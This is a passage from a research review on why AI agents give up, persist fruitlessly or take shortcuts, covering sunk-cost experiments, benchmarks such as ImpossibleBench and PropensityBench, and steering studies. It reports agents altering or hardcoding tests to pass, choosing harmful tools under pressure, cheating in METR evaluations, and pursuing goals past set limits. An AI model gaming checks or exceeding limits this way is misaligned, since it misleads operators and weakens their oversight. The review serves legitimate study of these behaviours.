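The counts support a drop in fruitless persistence among newer models better than they support a rise in early quitting. Each cause is measured as a share of failures, so when one nearly disappears, the others must make up more of the total. Leaving out the repeated actions, abandonment made up 8 of 19 failures for GPT-4 (42%) and 16 of 30 for o1 (53%), a difference that could easily be chance in samples this small. METR's researchers also point out that o1 failed on harder tasks, because it had solved more of the easy ones.

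Whether a run counts as giving up depends heavily on the definition. A more recent benchmark, *iOSWorld* (2026), tests agents that operate a phone for up to 50 steps. If a failed run ends before the limit, it counts as a "premature stop" when the agent has earned at least 0.67 of the available score, and as "gave up" when it has earned less. GPT-5.4 looked up the fare and arrival time for a ride, then stopped after 8 steps without pressing the final button to request it. A Claude Opus model stopped work on a plan for a sports event after 44 steps, with a score of 0.65, just below the cutoff. We can't tell from either label why the agent stopped. GPT-5.4 may have considered the task finished, or it may have held back from spending the user's money.

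### The dispute over shrinking reasoning

The best-known evidence that models might give up on hard problems comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). They gave reasoning models four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and gradually made the puzzles harder. At first the models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but they began to write less near the size where their accuracy collapsed, even though they were mostly far below their output limits. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

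Shojaee and colleagues read this as a limit on how far reasoning can scale. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models were choosing to stop. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen estimated 10 tokens per move, so a model with a 64,000-token limit could write out the solution for about 12 disks, yet most models' accuracy had collapsed before 9. He suggested that the models misjudged their own limits. When he asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

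That last result is weaker than it looks. Writing a program requires knowing the method, but listing the moves requires carrying it out hundreds of times without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues found that putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. They also found that with 8 disks, which need 255 moves, the first mistake came at around move 40. A model that had stopped only to save space would have left a correct but unfinished list.

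Another of the puzzles, River Crossing, raises problems for both sides' arguments. Pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked models as failing at something impossible. They removed those cases. But they had also found failures with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves, and the length of the answer can't explain those.

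Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks, which suggests that the length of the full answer was not the whole problem. Its total token use fell on the hardest puzzles, partly because early mistakes cut runs short. But the tokens per request also fell, which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues take as a sign that the model implicitly recognised that the task was infeasible.

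Two copies of the model then worked on the puzzle together. Unlike the single model, the pair kept using many tokens, and it often moved disks back and forth. So the same model could appear to give up early in one harness and persist without progress in another. Overall, the evidence suggests that these models cut some answers short to save space, but that most of the collapse came from mistakes they would have made anyway. A drop in reasoning length is therefore not enough to show that a model gave up early.

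### Finding out why an agent stopped

Suppose the agent at the failing test reports failure after a dozen edits, having used 30,000 of its 200,000 tokens. It may have stopped because of what further work seemed to cost or how little budget seemed to remain. It may be unable to make the repair. It may have a trained habit of stopping at such points. Or it may have correctly judged that nobody could make the test pass. (If its final message claims success, it hasn't quit at all, and the operator has a different problem.)

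The agent's explanation is a useful clue, but the Tower of Hanoi results show that it can't establish whether the agent stopped early. A better test is to copy the run just before it stopped and have the harness prompt each copy to continue until it succeeds or reaches the real limit. If 40 of 100 copies repair the program, the agent stopped early. If none do, more work probably wouldn't have helped.

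| Reason for stopping | Copies made to continue | Larger stated budget or lower stated cost | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cost or budget | Often succeed | Agent works longer | Correct the information the agent receives |
| Trained habit | Often succeed | Little change | Have the harness ask it to continue |
| Inability | Rarely succeed, though a stronger agent does | Any extra work rarely helps | Use another agent or divide the task |
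| Correct judgment | Never succeed, and neither does anyone else | Any extra work is wasted | Accept the report |

The budget and countdown experiments described above show whether an agent stopped early because it perceived a shortage or out of habit. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run that looks like habit. Given a research task with several stages, qwen3.7-max wrote down a hypothesis, announced "Ready for your next instruction", and ended the run after four turns and about 65 seconds, when it was very unlikely to be short of budget. Pausing for the user after each stage is often polite in a chat, and the model may have done the same here even though no user was going to reply. The experimenter could check by stating that no further instructions will come. If the model then keeps working, it had misread the situation, but if it still stops after the first stage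 of most tasks, a habit is more likely.

When the copies rarely succeed, the length of the original attempt gives some evidence about why the model gave up. *TopoBench* (2026) gave DeepSeek V3.2 hard spatial puzzles and found 464 failures in which the model openly gave up. These used about 42,400 tokens on average, compared with 34,600 for other failures and 21,800 for correct answers, and none used fewer than 22,000. This looks more like inability than unwillingness to try. But most of these attempts ended near the token limit, so the model may sometimes have given up because its budget was running out, and harder puzzles led to both longer attempts and more giving up. Stopping sooner on such problems might have lost nothing, since *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that accuracy on the hardest questions stayed low however long a model reasoned. The length of reasoning made much more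 difference on questions the model could sometimes solve.

Giving up on an impossible task doesn't prove good judgment, because an agent that gives up on everything will be right about the impossible tasks. The operator also needs a matching task that the agent can do, such as the same repair with the missing file restored. If the agent gives up on 80% of the impossible repairs and 10% of the possible ones, it can tell the two kinds apart. If the rates are 80% and 75%, it is right about the impossible repairs mostly by luck.

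## Testing whether past spending keeps an agent going

Suppose the agent at the failing test has made forty edits and is about to make another. It may continue because of the effort it has already spent, even though that effort can't improve its chance of success. The experiments on fruitless persistence don't rule this out, because none of them varied only the sunk cost.

### How past spending can reach a decision

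A person who has worked on a puzzle for forty minutes remembers doing so and may also be tired. An agent's model doesn't change during a run, so past spending can affect its next output only through the text it receives, which may include earlier edits and test results, or a counter showing the tokens or dollars used so far.

If the harness removes every record of past spending, the sunk cost can't affect the agent's decision, just as a hidden cap can't. The agent is then equally likely to continue whether the earlier work cost $2 or $200. The removal has to cover the agent's files too, since they may contain traces of the work, such as a version history with forty entries.

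### The history-swap test

Because an agent's past is text, an experimenter can replace it. She saves the program after the fortieth edit, makes many copies of the run, and gives them different histories that all end with the same files, error message and remaining budget. She then counts how many copies make another edit and how many report failure. An agent that considers only future costs and benefits should keep editing equally often, whichever history it is given.

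| What changes | Example | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the history | 10 or 40 earlier turns | The evidence about whether the repair is possible |
| Stated spending | $2 or $200 | The remaining budget |
| Who did the work | This agent or another one | The record of the work itself |

A researcher can't return human participants to an earlier state and give them a different past, as she can with a language-model agent. She can tell them that an imaginary project has already cost more, but if she makes them do more work themselves, they also become more tired and more practised.

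The length of the history is the hardest to change on its own, because forty failed edits are stronger evidence against success than ten. To keep the evidence the same, both histories could contain the same ten failed edits, and the longer one could add turns that reveal nothing about the repair, such as installing software. Long histories can also make a model less accurate, so the experiment needs a control history that is as long as the longer one but about unrelated work.

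Stated spending is easier to change. With 50,000 tokens left in both cases, a counter could show that the agent has used 10,000 of 60,000 or 150,000 of 200,000. The larger total might suggest that the operator values the repair more, so the experimenter should state in the prompt that the totals are random.

### Progress and evidence that look like a sunk cost

Without these controls, an agent that ignores sunk costs can seem to be influenced by them. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in any of ten files. Fixing it is worth 100 points, and checking a file has a decision cost of 20 points. With n files left, finding the bug takes (n + 1)/2 checks on average.

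| Failed checks so far | Chance that the next check finds the bug | Expected cost of finishing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 110 | Don't start |
| 2 | 12.5% | 90 | Continue |
| 5 | 20% | 60 | Continue |
| 8 | 50% | 30 | Continue |

The search isn't worth starting, but it is worth finishing after two failed checks, because each one leaves fewer files to search. Because of this partial progress, an observer comparing agents at different stages would find that those that had spent more were more willing to continue.

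The same spending can justify stopping if it also suggests that the task is harder than it looked. Suppose there was initially a 50% chance that the bug was in none of the ten files. After eight failed checks, the chance that it is in one of the last two is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

Checking both files would now gain about 17 points on average but use up about 38, so the agent should stop. A test for sunk cost therefore has to hold fixed both the remaining work and the chance of success.

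### An investment scenario

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials with one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to look for escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because of earlier investment. They started from a classic experiment in which people were most likely to keep funding a failing company division when they had chosen it themselves.

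In the first study, the model chose one of two divisions to receive $10 million, learned how the company had done over the next five years, then divided another $20 million between the two. In other trials, a predecessor had made the first choice.

| Who chose the division | Later results | Average share of the $20 million it received |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Poor | $4.65 million |
| The model | Good | $14.41 million |
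| A predecessor | Poor | $5.18 million |
| A predecessor | Good | $14.19 million |

The model moved money away from the failing division, and it moved slightly more when it had chosen the first investment itself than when a predecessor had. This is the opposite of the human result. But the first investment was always $10 million, so the study tests the effect of responsibility, not the effect of the size of the sunk cost. When the model had made the first choice, the prompt also included a warning that its continued employment depended on sound judgment, which might explain the small difference.

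In another study, o4-mini advised an executive who had made the first investment. It never supported his plan to reinvest when the results were poor, but it supported reinvestment in only 5.6% of trials when they were good, so the poor results may have had little to do with its refusals.

Barkett and colleagues also had two agents exchange three rounds of messages before deciding. They report escalation in 46.2% of trials when one agent decided and the other advised, and in 99.2% when the two were peers. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define escalation for this study. It also gives the same two figures as the average shares that one division received, which would make the overall average about 73%, but it reports 48.7%. Every pair was responsible for an investment that had failed, so there was no comparison to show whether past investment caused the result.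 The peers may simply have tended to agree on one division.

### Whose persistence role-play measures

In the last study, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades. The character owned stock options tied to the division, faced losing his job, was getting divorced and had a child's college tuition to pay. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

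This is weak evidence of a sunk-cost effect. The study had no version without the personal pressures, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The stock options gave the character a forward-looking reason to support the division. The prompt also included an instruction to decide as a leader confronting sunk costs, which may have suggested the expected answer.

A more basic problem is that the model had spent nothing on the division. It read about two decades of commitment in a prompt and gave a single answer, which may have been its prediction of what such a man would do. An experimenter could check by asking other copies of the model what the executive would probably do and what he ought to do. If the role-play answers matched the predictions but not the recommendations, the model would be portraying a person, and the result might not apply to its own work on a failing test. The result would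 still matter to an operator who gives an agent a detailed human persona and lets it make decisions.

### Escalation in bias benchmarks

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases. In their escalation test, a model reads about a past decision and evidence that it was wrong, then rates, from 0% to 100%, its intention to change the decision. As in the investment study, only responsibility varies: the prompt attributes the decision either to the model or to someone else. If the model's intention is 70% for its own decision and 80% for the other person's, the score is (80 − 70)/80 = 0.125, on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.12, a small effect in the same direction as in humans.

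*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes sunk cost among its judgment biases and takes the test items for that group from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. It describes the benchmark as showing that models recommend continuing failing projects when a prompt mentions sunk costs. But the benchmark's escalation test changes who made the decision, not whether the prompt mentions a cost.

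*CogBias* reports its main judgment result as an average over all 30 biases, with the answers of three models shifting by between −2.7 and −7.7 points on a 100-point scale. Opposite effects can cancel out in this average, so it is weak evidence about escalation. Instructions meant to reduce bias also lowered accuracy on the judgment items by 4.4 points on average, so a warning about sunk costs may not help.

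*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tests the effect of past spending more directly, by comparing how often a model continues a project with and without a stated earlier investment. Such an investment raises the rate of continuing by about 35 percentage points in people, but it had no effect in GPT-OSS-120B.

The classic experiments are probably in models' training data, so Bose also varied whether the prompt named the experiment and whether the scenario was a textbook one or newly invented. The same model agreed with a group's wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the prompt named a famous conformity experiment, and 0% of the time when the prompt didn't name it. Naming the sunk-cost experiment produced no such change. This is good evidence against a sunk-cost effect in short scenarios, though only for one model. Bose also cites a study by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible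 sunk-cost effects in eight models.

### Tests over many steps

An agent that works for many turns might behave differently from a model that reads one scenario. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a task in which the player collects animals over a series of trials and can persist with a goal or abandon it. The study calculates how valuable abandoning the goal must be before a player is as likely to abandon it as to persist. At least one model matched human behaviour, but the human data were public, so the model may have learned the pattern from that data in training.

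Xiao and Yu's *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports the closest experiment to a history swap. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, and gave agents 12 tool calls to answer a question that required linking several facts. Before an agent started, they inserted up to ten steps of work on a dead end into its history, as if it had taken those steps itself. The inserted steps didn't count toward the budget, so the agent still had all 12 calls.

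Xiao and Yu then recorded whether the agent switched to a productive line of search. Let p₀ be the rate of switching with no history, p_N the rate with a neutral history of the same length and structure as the dead-end one, and p_D the rate with ten dead-end steps. The total reduction in switching is

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

The first bracket measures the effect of having a long history, and the second measures the additional effect of that history being about a dead end. A separate comparison varied whether identical work was described as the agent's own or someone else's. The table gives the reductions in percentage points for six of the models.

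| Model | Long history | Dead-end content | Work described as its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | 17.4 | −3.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 13.0 | 63.5 | −8.0 |

A record of work on a dead end made most models less likely to change direction, but the effect was usually modest. Claude Opus 5 still changed direction on about 85% of the questions. Describing the work as the agent's own made no detectable difference in any model, which counts against the idea that agents persist because they feel responsible for earlier work.

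The dead-end effect could be a sunk-cost effect, but it could also have other causes. The two histories contain equal amounts of work but differ in how much of it went into the dead end and in what the agent has read. The agent may imitate the earlier searches in its history, or the documents it found may look like promising leads. The measure also treats an agent that wasted eight calls on the dead end before switching the same as one that switched at once. Finally, changing the line of search is a smaller step than giving up the task.

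No published study appears to have varied only the stated spending in a real multi-turn task. The search experiment could be adapted to do this by giving every agent the same ten dead-end steps and having the harness report that they had cost $1 in some runs and $100 in others. If agents switched less often when the stated cost was $100, the sunk cost itself would be affecting them.

An operator with a stuck agent doesn't have to wait for that result, because the harness can start a fresh agent on the same files. Qwen3-Next switched 76.5 percentage points more often with no history than with ten dead-end steps. The fresh agent may repeat failed edits if it doesn't know about them, so the operator could give it a short list of what failed, leaving out the full record and the amount already spent. The list might make the agent somewhat more likely to persist with the old approach, which the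 operator can check by running copies with and without the list.

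## Testing predictions about shortcuts

After forty failed edits, the agent working on the failing test could also make the test pass without fixing the program, either by changing the test or by writing code that handles only the case the test checks. This would be a shortcut, an action that gets a task counted as done without doing what was asked. Researchers usually call it reward hacking or cheating. The quitting rule has so far compared only continuing and stopping, so it needs to include shortcuts as a third option.

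### Honest work, quitting and the shortcut

Let V be the value of having the task counted as done, and Q the value of stopping with an honest report. Honest work succeeds with probability p_h and has effort cost E_h. The shortcut succeeds with probability p_s, has effort cost E_s, and brings a penalty of size L with probability d. In the example, V = 1 and Q = 0.

| Option | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|
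| Honest work | p_h × V − E_h | 0.1 × 1 − 0.2 = −0.1 |
| Quitting | Q | 0 |
| Shortcut | p_s × V − E_s − d × L | 0.8 × 1 − 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6 |

The agent should quit when it has only the first two options, but take the shortcut when it has all three. If the penalty rises from 0.5 to 3, the shortcut is worth 0.75 − 0.9 = −0.15, and quitting is best again. The shortcut stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 2.5.

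The model predicts more shortcuts as the effort cost of honest work rises. Suppose honest work has a 90% chance of success and the shortcut is worth 0.6. Honest work is worth 0.7 at an effort cost of 0.2, but only 0.5 at a cost of 0.4, which makes the shortcut the better choice.

It also predicts fewer shortcuts when the agent can honestly report failure and values doing so. If a shortcut is worth 0.6 to the agent and reporting failure is worth 0, adding the option to report may change nothing. If reporting is worth 0.7, the agent should report instead of taking the shortcut.

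However, taking a shortcut doesn't show that effort has a cost. If we set both effort costs in the example to zero, honest work is worth 0.1 and the shortcut 0.65. If the training reward depends only on passed tests, with no penalty for shortcuts, the shortcut's value rises to 0.8 while honest work stays at 0.1. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) connects this to economics, where Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that workers with several duties shift their effort towards the ones an employer can easily measure. To find out whether effort cost matters, an experimenter has to change the cost of honest work and keep the reward fixed.

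### Impossible tasks with an exit

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test expects it to answer that 7 is not prime. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions when the two conflicted, so an agent could pass the tests only by taking a dishonest shortcut.

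In tasks based on repairs to real software, GPT-5 took a shortcut 76% of the time when Zhong and colleagues had changed one expected value in the tests, and 54% of the time when they had added a second test that contradicted the first. On self-contained programming puzzles with one changed value, it took a shortcut only 2.9% of the time.

In these runs, the harness required a fixed number of turns and gave feedback after each failed submission, so an agent that found the fault could not end the run by reporting it. Zhong and colleagues then let an agent that found an error in the task write a set phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run at once. GPT-5's rate of shortcuts fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

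The results for the two OpenAI models match the three-option model's prediction, but two other things could explain part of the fall. The instruction about the exit also told the agents that tasks might contain errors and that somebody would want to know about them. The exit also ended the run, so an agent that used it early had no later turns in which to take a shortcut.

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested the effects of a tool for reporting faults and a written policy against altering tests or hardcoding answers, separately and together. She gave eight models nine programming problems that they could solve but whose tests were faulty, for example because they rejected some correct solutions. Each model attempted each problem five times per condition.

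| Condition | Runs with a shortcut | Runs in which the agent used the reporting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | |
| One-line instruction only | 16.9% | |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Policy only | 9.7% | |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 26.4% |

Agents that filed a report almost never also took a shortcut. All the agents could have mentioned the fault in their final answers without any tool, but they seldom did. They raised a concern in their reasoning or code comments in 797 of 1,800 runs, but in their final answers in only 213. Gomez concludes that agents won't necessarily use an exit that is available, which fits the model's requirement that the agent also value the exit. Her prompts told agents with the tool that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests", so we can't tell how well the tool would work without that advice.

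The agents don't seem to have used the exit to save work. Runs with both the tool and the policy cost about as much as runs with neither and contained about as many messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reported most often, had longer runs when it filed a report than when it didn't. The exit probably worked by making an honest report more attractive, although agents may also have reported more often on problems that took longer anyway.

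The averages don't hold for every model. Gemini 3.5 Flash took more shortcuts with the tool alone or the policy alone than with neither, and the two Gemini models accounted for every shortcut that remained when agents had both. Gomez also counted any change to the test files as a shortcut. In 70 of roughly 190 such runs across the four main conditions, the agent changed a test file but also submitted a correct solution, so it had done the assigned work.

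### Time, resources and other pressures

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested a more serious kind of shortcut. Its 5,874 simulated tasks covered cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which means an AI system spreading copies of itself. In each task the agent had a safe tool and a harmful one, and was told that either would complete the task. The instructions warned against using the harmful tool and described the damage that tool would do. But every valid call to the safe tool returned an error.

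The experimenters then applied one of six kinds of pressure, including shortages of time, money and other resources, at different intensities. All six made models more likely to use the harmful tool. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool most often, 79.0% of the time on the study's overall measure. Of the four models that Sehwag and colleagues examined most closely, o3 chose it least often.

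These results show that pressure promotes shortcuts, but they don't show that effort cost has a special role, even in the effects of time and resource pressure. The other kinds of pressure included threats to the agent's continued operation and the prospect of more power, which don't raise the effort cost of honest work. The safe tool also never worked, so honest work could not have succeeded however much effort the agent put in.

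The size of the expected penalty may matter too. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tool's function and the warnings stayed the same. In the three-option model, the new name could have made the harm seem less likely or less serious. o4-mini may also have reacted to the alarming name itself without weighing any consequences.

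*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) groups small budgets, deadlines and unreliable tools as "agentic pressure". For predicting a choice, they are better treated separately. A small budget lowers the chance that honest work succeeds, a deadline makes late success worth less, and an unreliable tool can lower the chance of success and raise the effort needed. An honest exit should help with all three, but a larger budget would help only with the first.

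Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested two pressures on newer models. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with four valid tests and one that contradicted the instructions. Five models attempted every task with no pressure, with a prompt about repeated failure, and with a threat of shutdown. The planned analysis combined the two pressures and found an increase in shortcuts that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a later, exploratory analysis of the three models that took any shortcuts, repeated failure raised the shortcut rate from 68% to 86%, while the rate under the shutdown threat was 67%.

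This increase fits the model because repeated failure lowers the apparent chance of honest success. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average rate of shortcuts from 33% to 38%. This smaller effect also fits, although extra submissions also give an agent more opportunities to take a shortcut. The shutdown threat is harder to fit because it should have made failure worse and the shortcut more attractive, unless the language models treated the threat as not credible.

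Ozer and Nti also told some agents that a human auditor would review every change to a file, which should raise the chance of a penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol's shortcut rate fell from 97% to 75%. Kimi K3, which they tested later, went from 57 shortcuts in 60 runs to 26. The rates for Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly changed. As with pressure, the planned test across models was inconclusive after correction.

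### When honest work gets dearer

Few experiments bear on the prediction that distinguishes effort cost from the other explanations. Impossible tasks can't test it, because extra effort makes no difference to an option that always fails. Zhong and colleagues compared tasks of different difficulty and found more shortcuts on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones.

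This counts against the simple idea that agents cheat when work is hard. But on a hard task the shortcut may also take more work, since the agent still has to understand the code before it can make the tests pass. The study also measured shortcuts by how often agents passed, so it would have missed failed attempts at shortcuts on hard tasks. The three-option model can fit the result, but only if it isn't used to make predictions from difficulty alone.

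*BAITBENCH* (2026) comes closer to a test by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Judge models classified 57.1% of the submitted solutions as shortcuts. The rate fell as the datasets grew, which *BAITBENCH* attributes to the honest pattern being easier to learn from more data. If so, agents took shortcuts more often when honest work was less promising.

However, a larger dataset mainly raises the chance that honest work succeeds, and may not reduce the effort at all. The task labelled "no-signal" also had a shortcut rate of only 16.3%, compared with 82.5% for the task with the highest rate. If the no-signal task really offered nothing to learn, honest work was hopeless there and shortcuts should have been common. This comparison is not decisive, because the tasks also differed in their shortcuts.

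In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), agents made economic decisions over 30 simulated periods while their performance targets rose in steps. Some began to break rules they had followed at first, while others followed them throughout. Again, either of two effects could explain the rule-breaking, because a higher target is harder to meet honestly and may also suggest to the agent that results matter more than rules. The earlier report of Devin taking shortcuts near a supposed context limit is ambiguous in the same way.

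A cleaner experiment would vary the effort required by a task that agents can do reliably. One group of agents might have to correct a list of 10 records and another a list of 100, for the same credit. Both groups would have a flawed checker that they could satisfy equally easily without doing the work. The experimenter would first use a sound checker to confirm that agents succeed equally often with both lists, and would keep the budget far above what either list needs. If agents then took more shortcuts with the longer list, effort cost would be a good explanation. No study described here has made this comparison.

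### How shortcuts distort a measurement

Shortcuts also affect what we can learn about an agent's ability to finish long tasks. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed.

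| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs. METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. Counting a shortcut as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have succeeded without it. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and leaving it out discards the tasks on which the model took shortcuts most.

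Without the cheating attempts, METR had no data for several of its informative long tasks, so every attempt at them involved cheating. We would expect this if long honest work were costly to the model. But long tasks are also harder to complete, and their environments may contain more bugs to exploit. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

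### Trained reward-seeking

If training rewarded an agent for passing tests regardless of how it passed them, the agent may have learned to take shortcuts however much effort honest work takes. *The Troy Moment* (2026) cites earlier research in which models that had learned mild forms of gaming went on to tamper with the reward itself. Gomez describes OpenAI's analysis of a training run that rewarded attempts to explore beyond the permitted environment, and in which those attempts became more common. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long-running work often kept pursuing its goal past set limits, where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

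The differences between models in Ozer and Nti's experiment also suggest that training plays a role, because all seven models, including two added later, had the same tasks, tools and prompts.

| Model | Shortcuts in 120 runs | Shortcuts that the agent clearly explained to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
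| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

Effort cost is unlikely to explain a range from 0% to 100%, because the tasks were small, such as checking for a palindrome, and writing the honest solution took little work. The Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 runs, so they did not need an easier task to be honest. But the results don't show how training made the difference. A model may take fewer shortcuts because its training never rewarded them, or because later training taught it to report problems.

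The models' written answers about shortcuts poorly predicted their behavior, so an operator can't check for a tendency to take shortcuts by asking. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each answered 200 written dilemmas and never chose the shortcut.

### Misunderstood instructions

Some apparent shortcuts may be attempts to follow a confusing request. Ozer and Nti told the agents to implement the function as described, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. An agent could reasonably have interpreted either requirement as the more important one.

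In another 280 runs, they also told the models that the description took priority over any test that contradicted it, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models took a shortcut, not even Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had done so every time before. Stricter prompts had a similar effect on some models in *ImpossibleBench*. On programming puzzles whose tests contradicted each other, these prompts reduced GPT-5's shortcut rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still took shortcuts 33% of the time.

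These large effects make misunderstanding a serious rival to the cost account. However, in 97% of the 467 runs with a shortcut, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test and the description conflicted, and in 34% it called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. The agents may have been unsure which requirement took priority, but many of them had evidently not mistaken the shortcut for ordinary work.

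The added instruction also made an honest exit more valuable, because it told agents that a report would be acceptable. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could tell one group of agents only that the description takes priority, and another only that a report is acceptable. Clearer instructions don't always reduce shortcuts. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt about the validity of the results lowered the rate of shortcuts by only 6.2 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro took more shortcuts with the prompt than without it.

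### Representations of desperation

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests an explanation closer to human psychology. It summarises a paper of the same title by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), who looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns associated with 171 emotion words.

A model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write stories about characters who felt a particular emotion, averaged its activations as it read the stories, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a vector for each emotion, which they could use to measure how strongly the vector was present in the model's activations on other text, or add to the activations to steer the model.

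On programming tasks with impossible requirements, the "desperate" vector was weak during the model's first attempt. It grew stronger after each failure, peaked when the model considered a shortcut, and subsided once the shortcut had passed the tests. In another session, it became active when the model noticed that it was using up its token budget. Steering with this vector made shortcuts more common, sometimes with no emotional language in the model's reasoning, which read as calm and methodical. Shortcuts became less common under steering with the "calm" vector.

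The steering results are good evidence that these representations influence the model's use of shortcuts, but not that the model feels desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that it does, and they found no lasting emotional state. The vectors mostly reflected whatever emotion was relevant to the text the model was reading or about to write.

This account may be compatible with the three-option model. A representation that grows stronger with each failure, or as a budget runs down, could be part of how the language model represents that honest work is unlikely to succeed. Steering would then promote shortcuts by making the model underestimate its chance of succeeding honestly. Alternatively, the vector may make the agent behave like desperate characters in human writing, whatever the agent's prospects are.

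Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, found some support for the idea that such representations track prospects. They used everyday stories without cheating to extract a direction for how badly a task is going. In three open models, activity along this direction rose as failures accumulated, and on difficult or impossible programming tasks it rose in the turns before a shortcut. Subtracting a moderate amount of it reduced shortcuts in Qwen3.6-27B more than steering against desperation did. When they subtracted more, the agent began to interpret failing tests as passing. The direction therefore seems to carry information about results, and some of the reduction in shortcuts may have occurred because the agent no longer registered how badly it was doing.

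In GPT-OSS-20B, the same measure distinguished runs with shortcuts from honest successes, but not from honest failures. A task going badly was evidently not enough to make that model cheat. Some other factor determined whether it took the shortcut or failed honestly, and under the three-option model, the value of the exit is one candidate. An experimenter could steer agents towards desperation both with and without an exit that they value. If desperation only makes honest work look hopeless, most of the steered agents that have such an exit should use it. If they take the shortcut anyway, the desperation representation is promoting shortcuts more directly.

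## Fatigue, depletion and boredom in an agent

The puzzle solver may give up because she is tired or bored, or because concentrating has become unpleasant. After forty failed edits, the agent trying to fix the failing test has a longer history in its context window, but the model itself hasn't changed. Whether tiredness or boredom could still explain its behaviour depends on what these states do in people.

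| Variable | What it does in the human theory | What an agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Self-control draws on a limited store, so one task leaves less for the next | A store that work drains, later tasks draw on and rest refills |
| Fatigue | Signals the value of pausing to process past experience | Processing that improves later work but delays action, and that the agent does more of when it is worth more |
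| Boredom | Signals the value of finding out about other options | Options of uncertain value, later chances to use what it learns, and choices that respond to both |
| Felt effort | Discourages further work by being unpleasant | An unpleasant experience with the same effect |

### Self-control as a limited store

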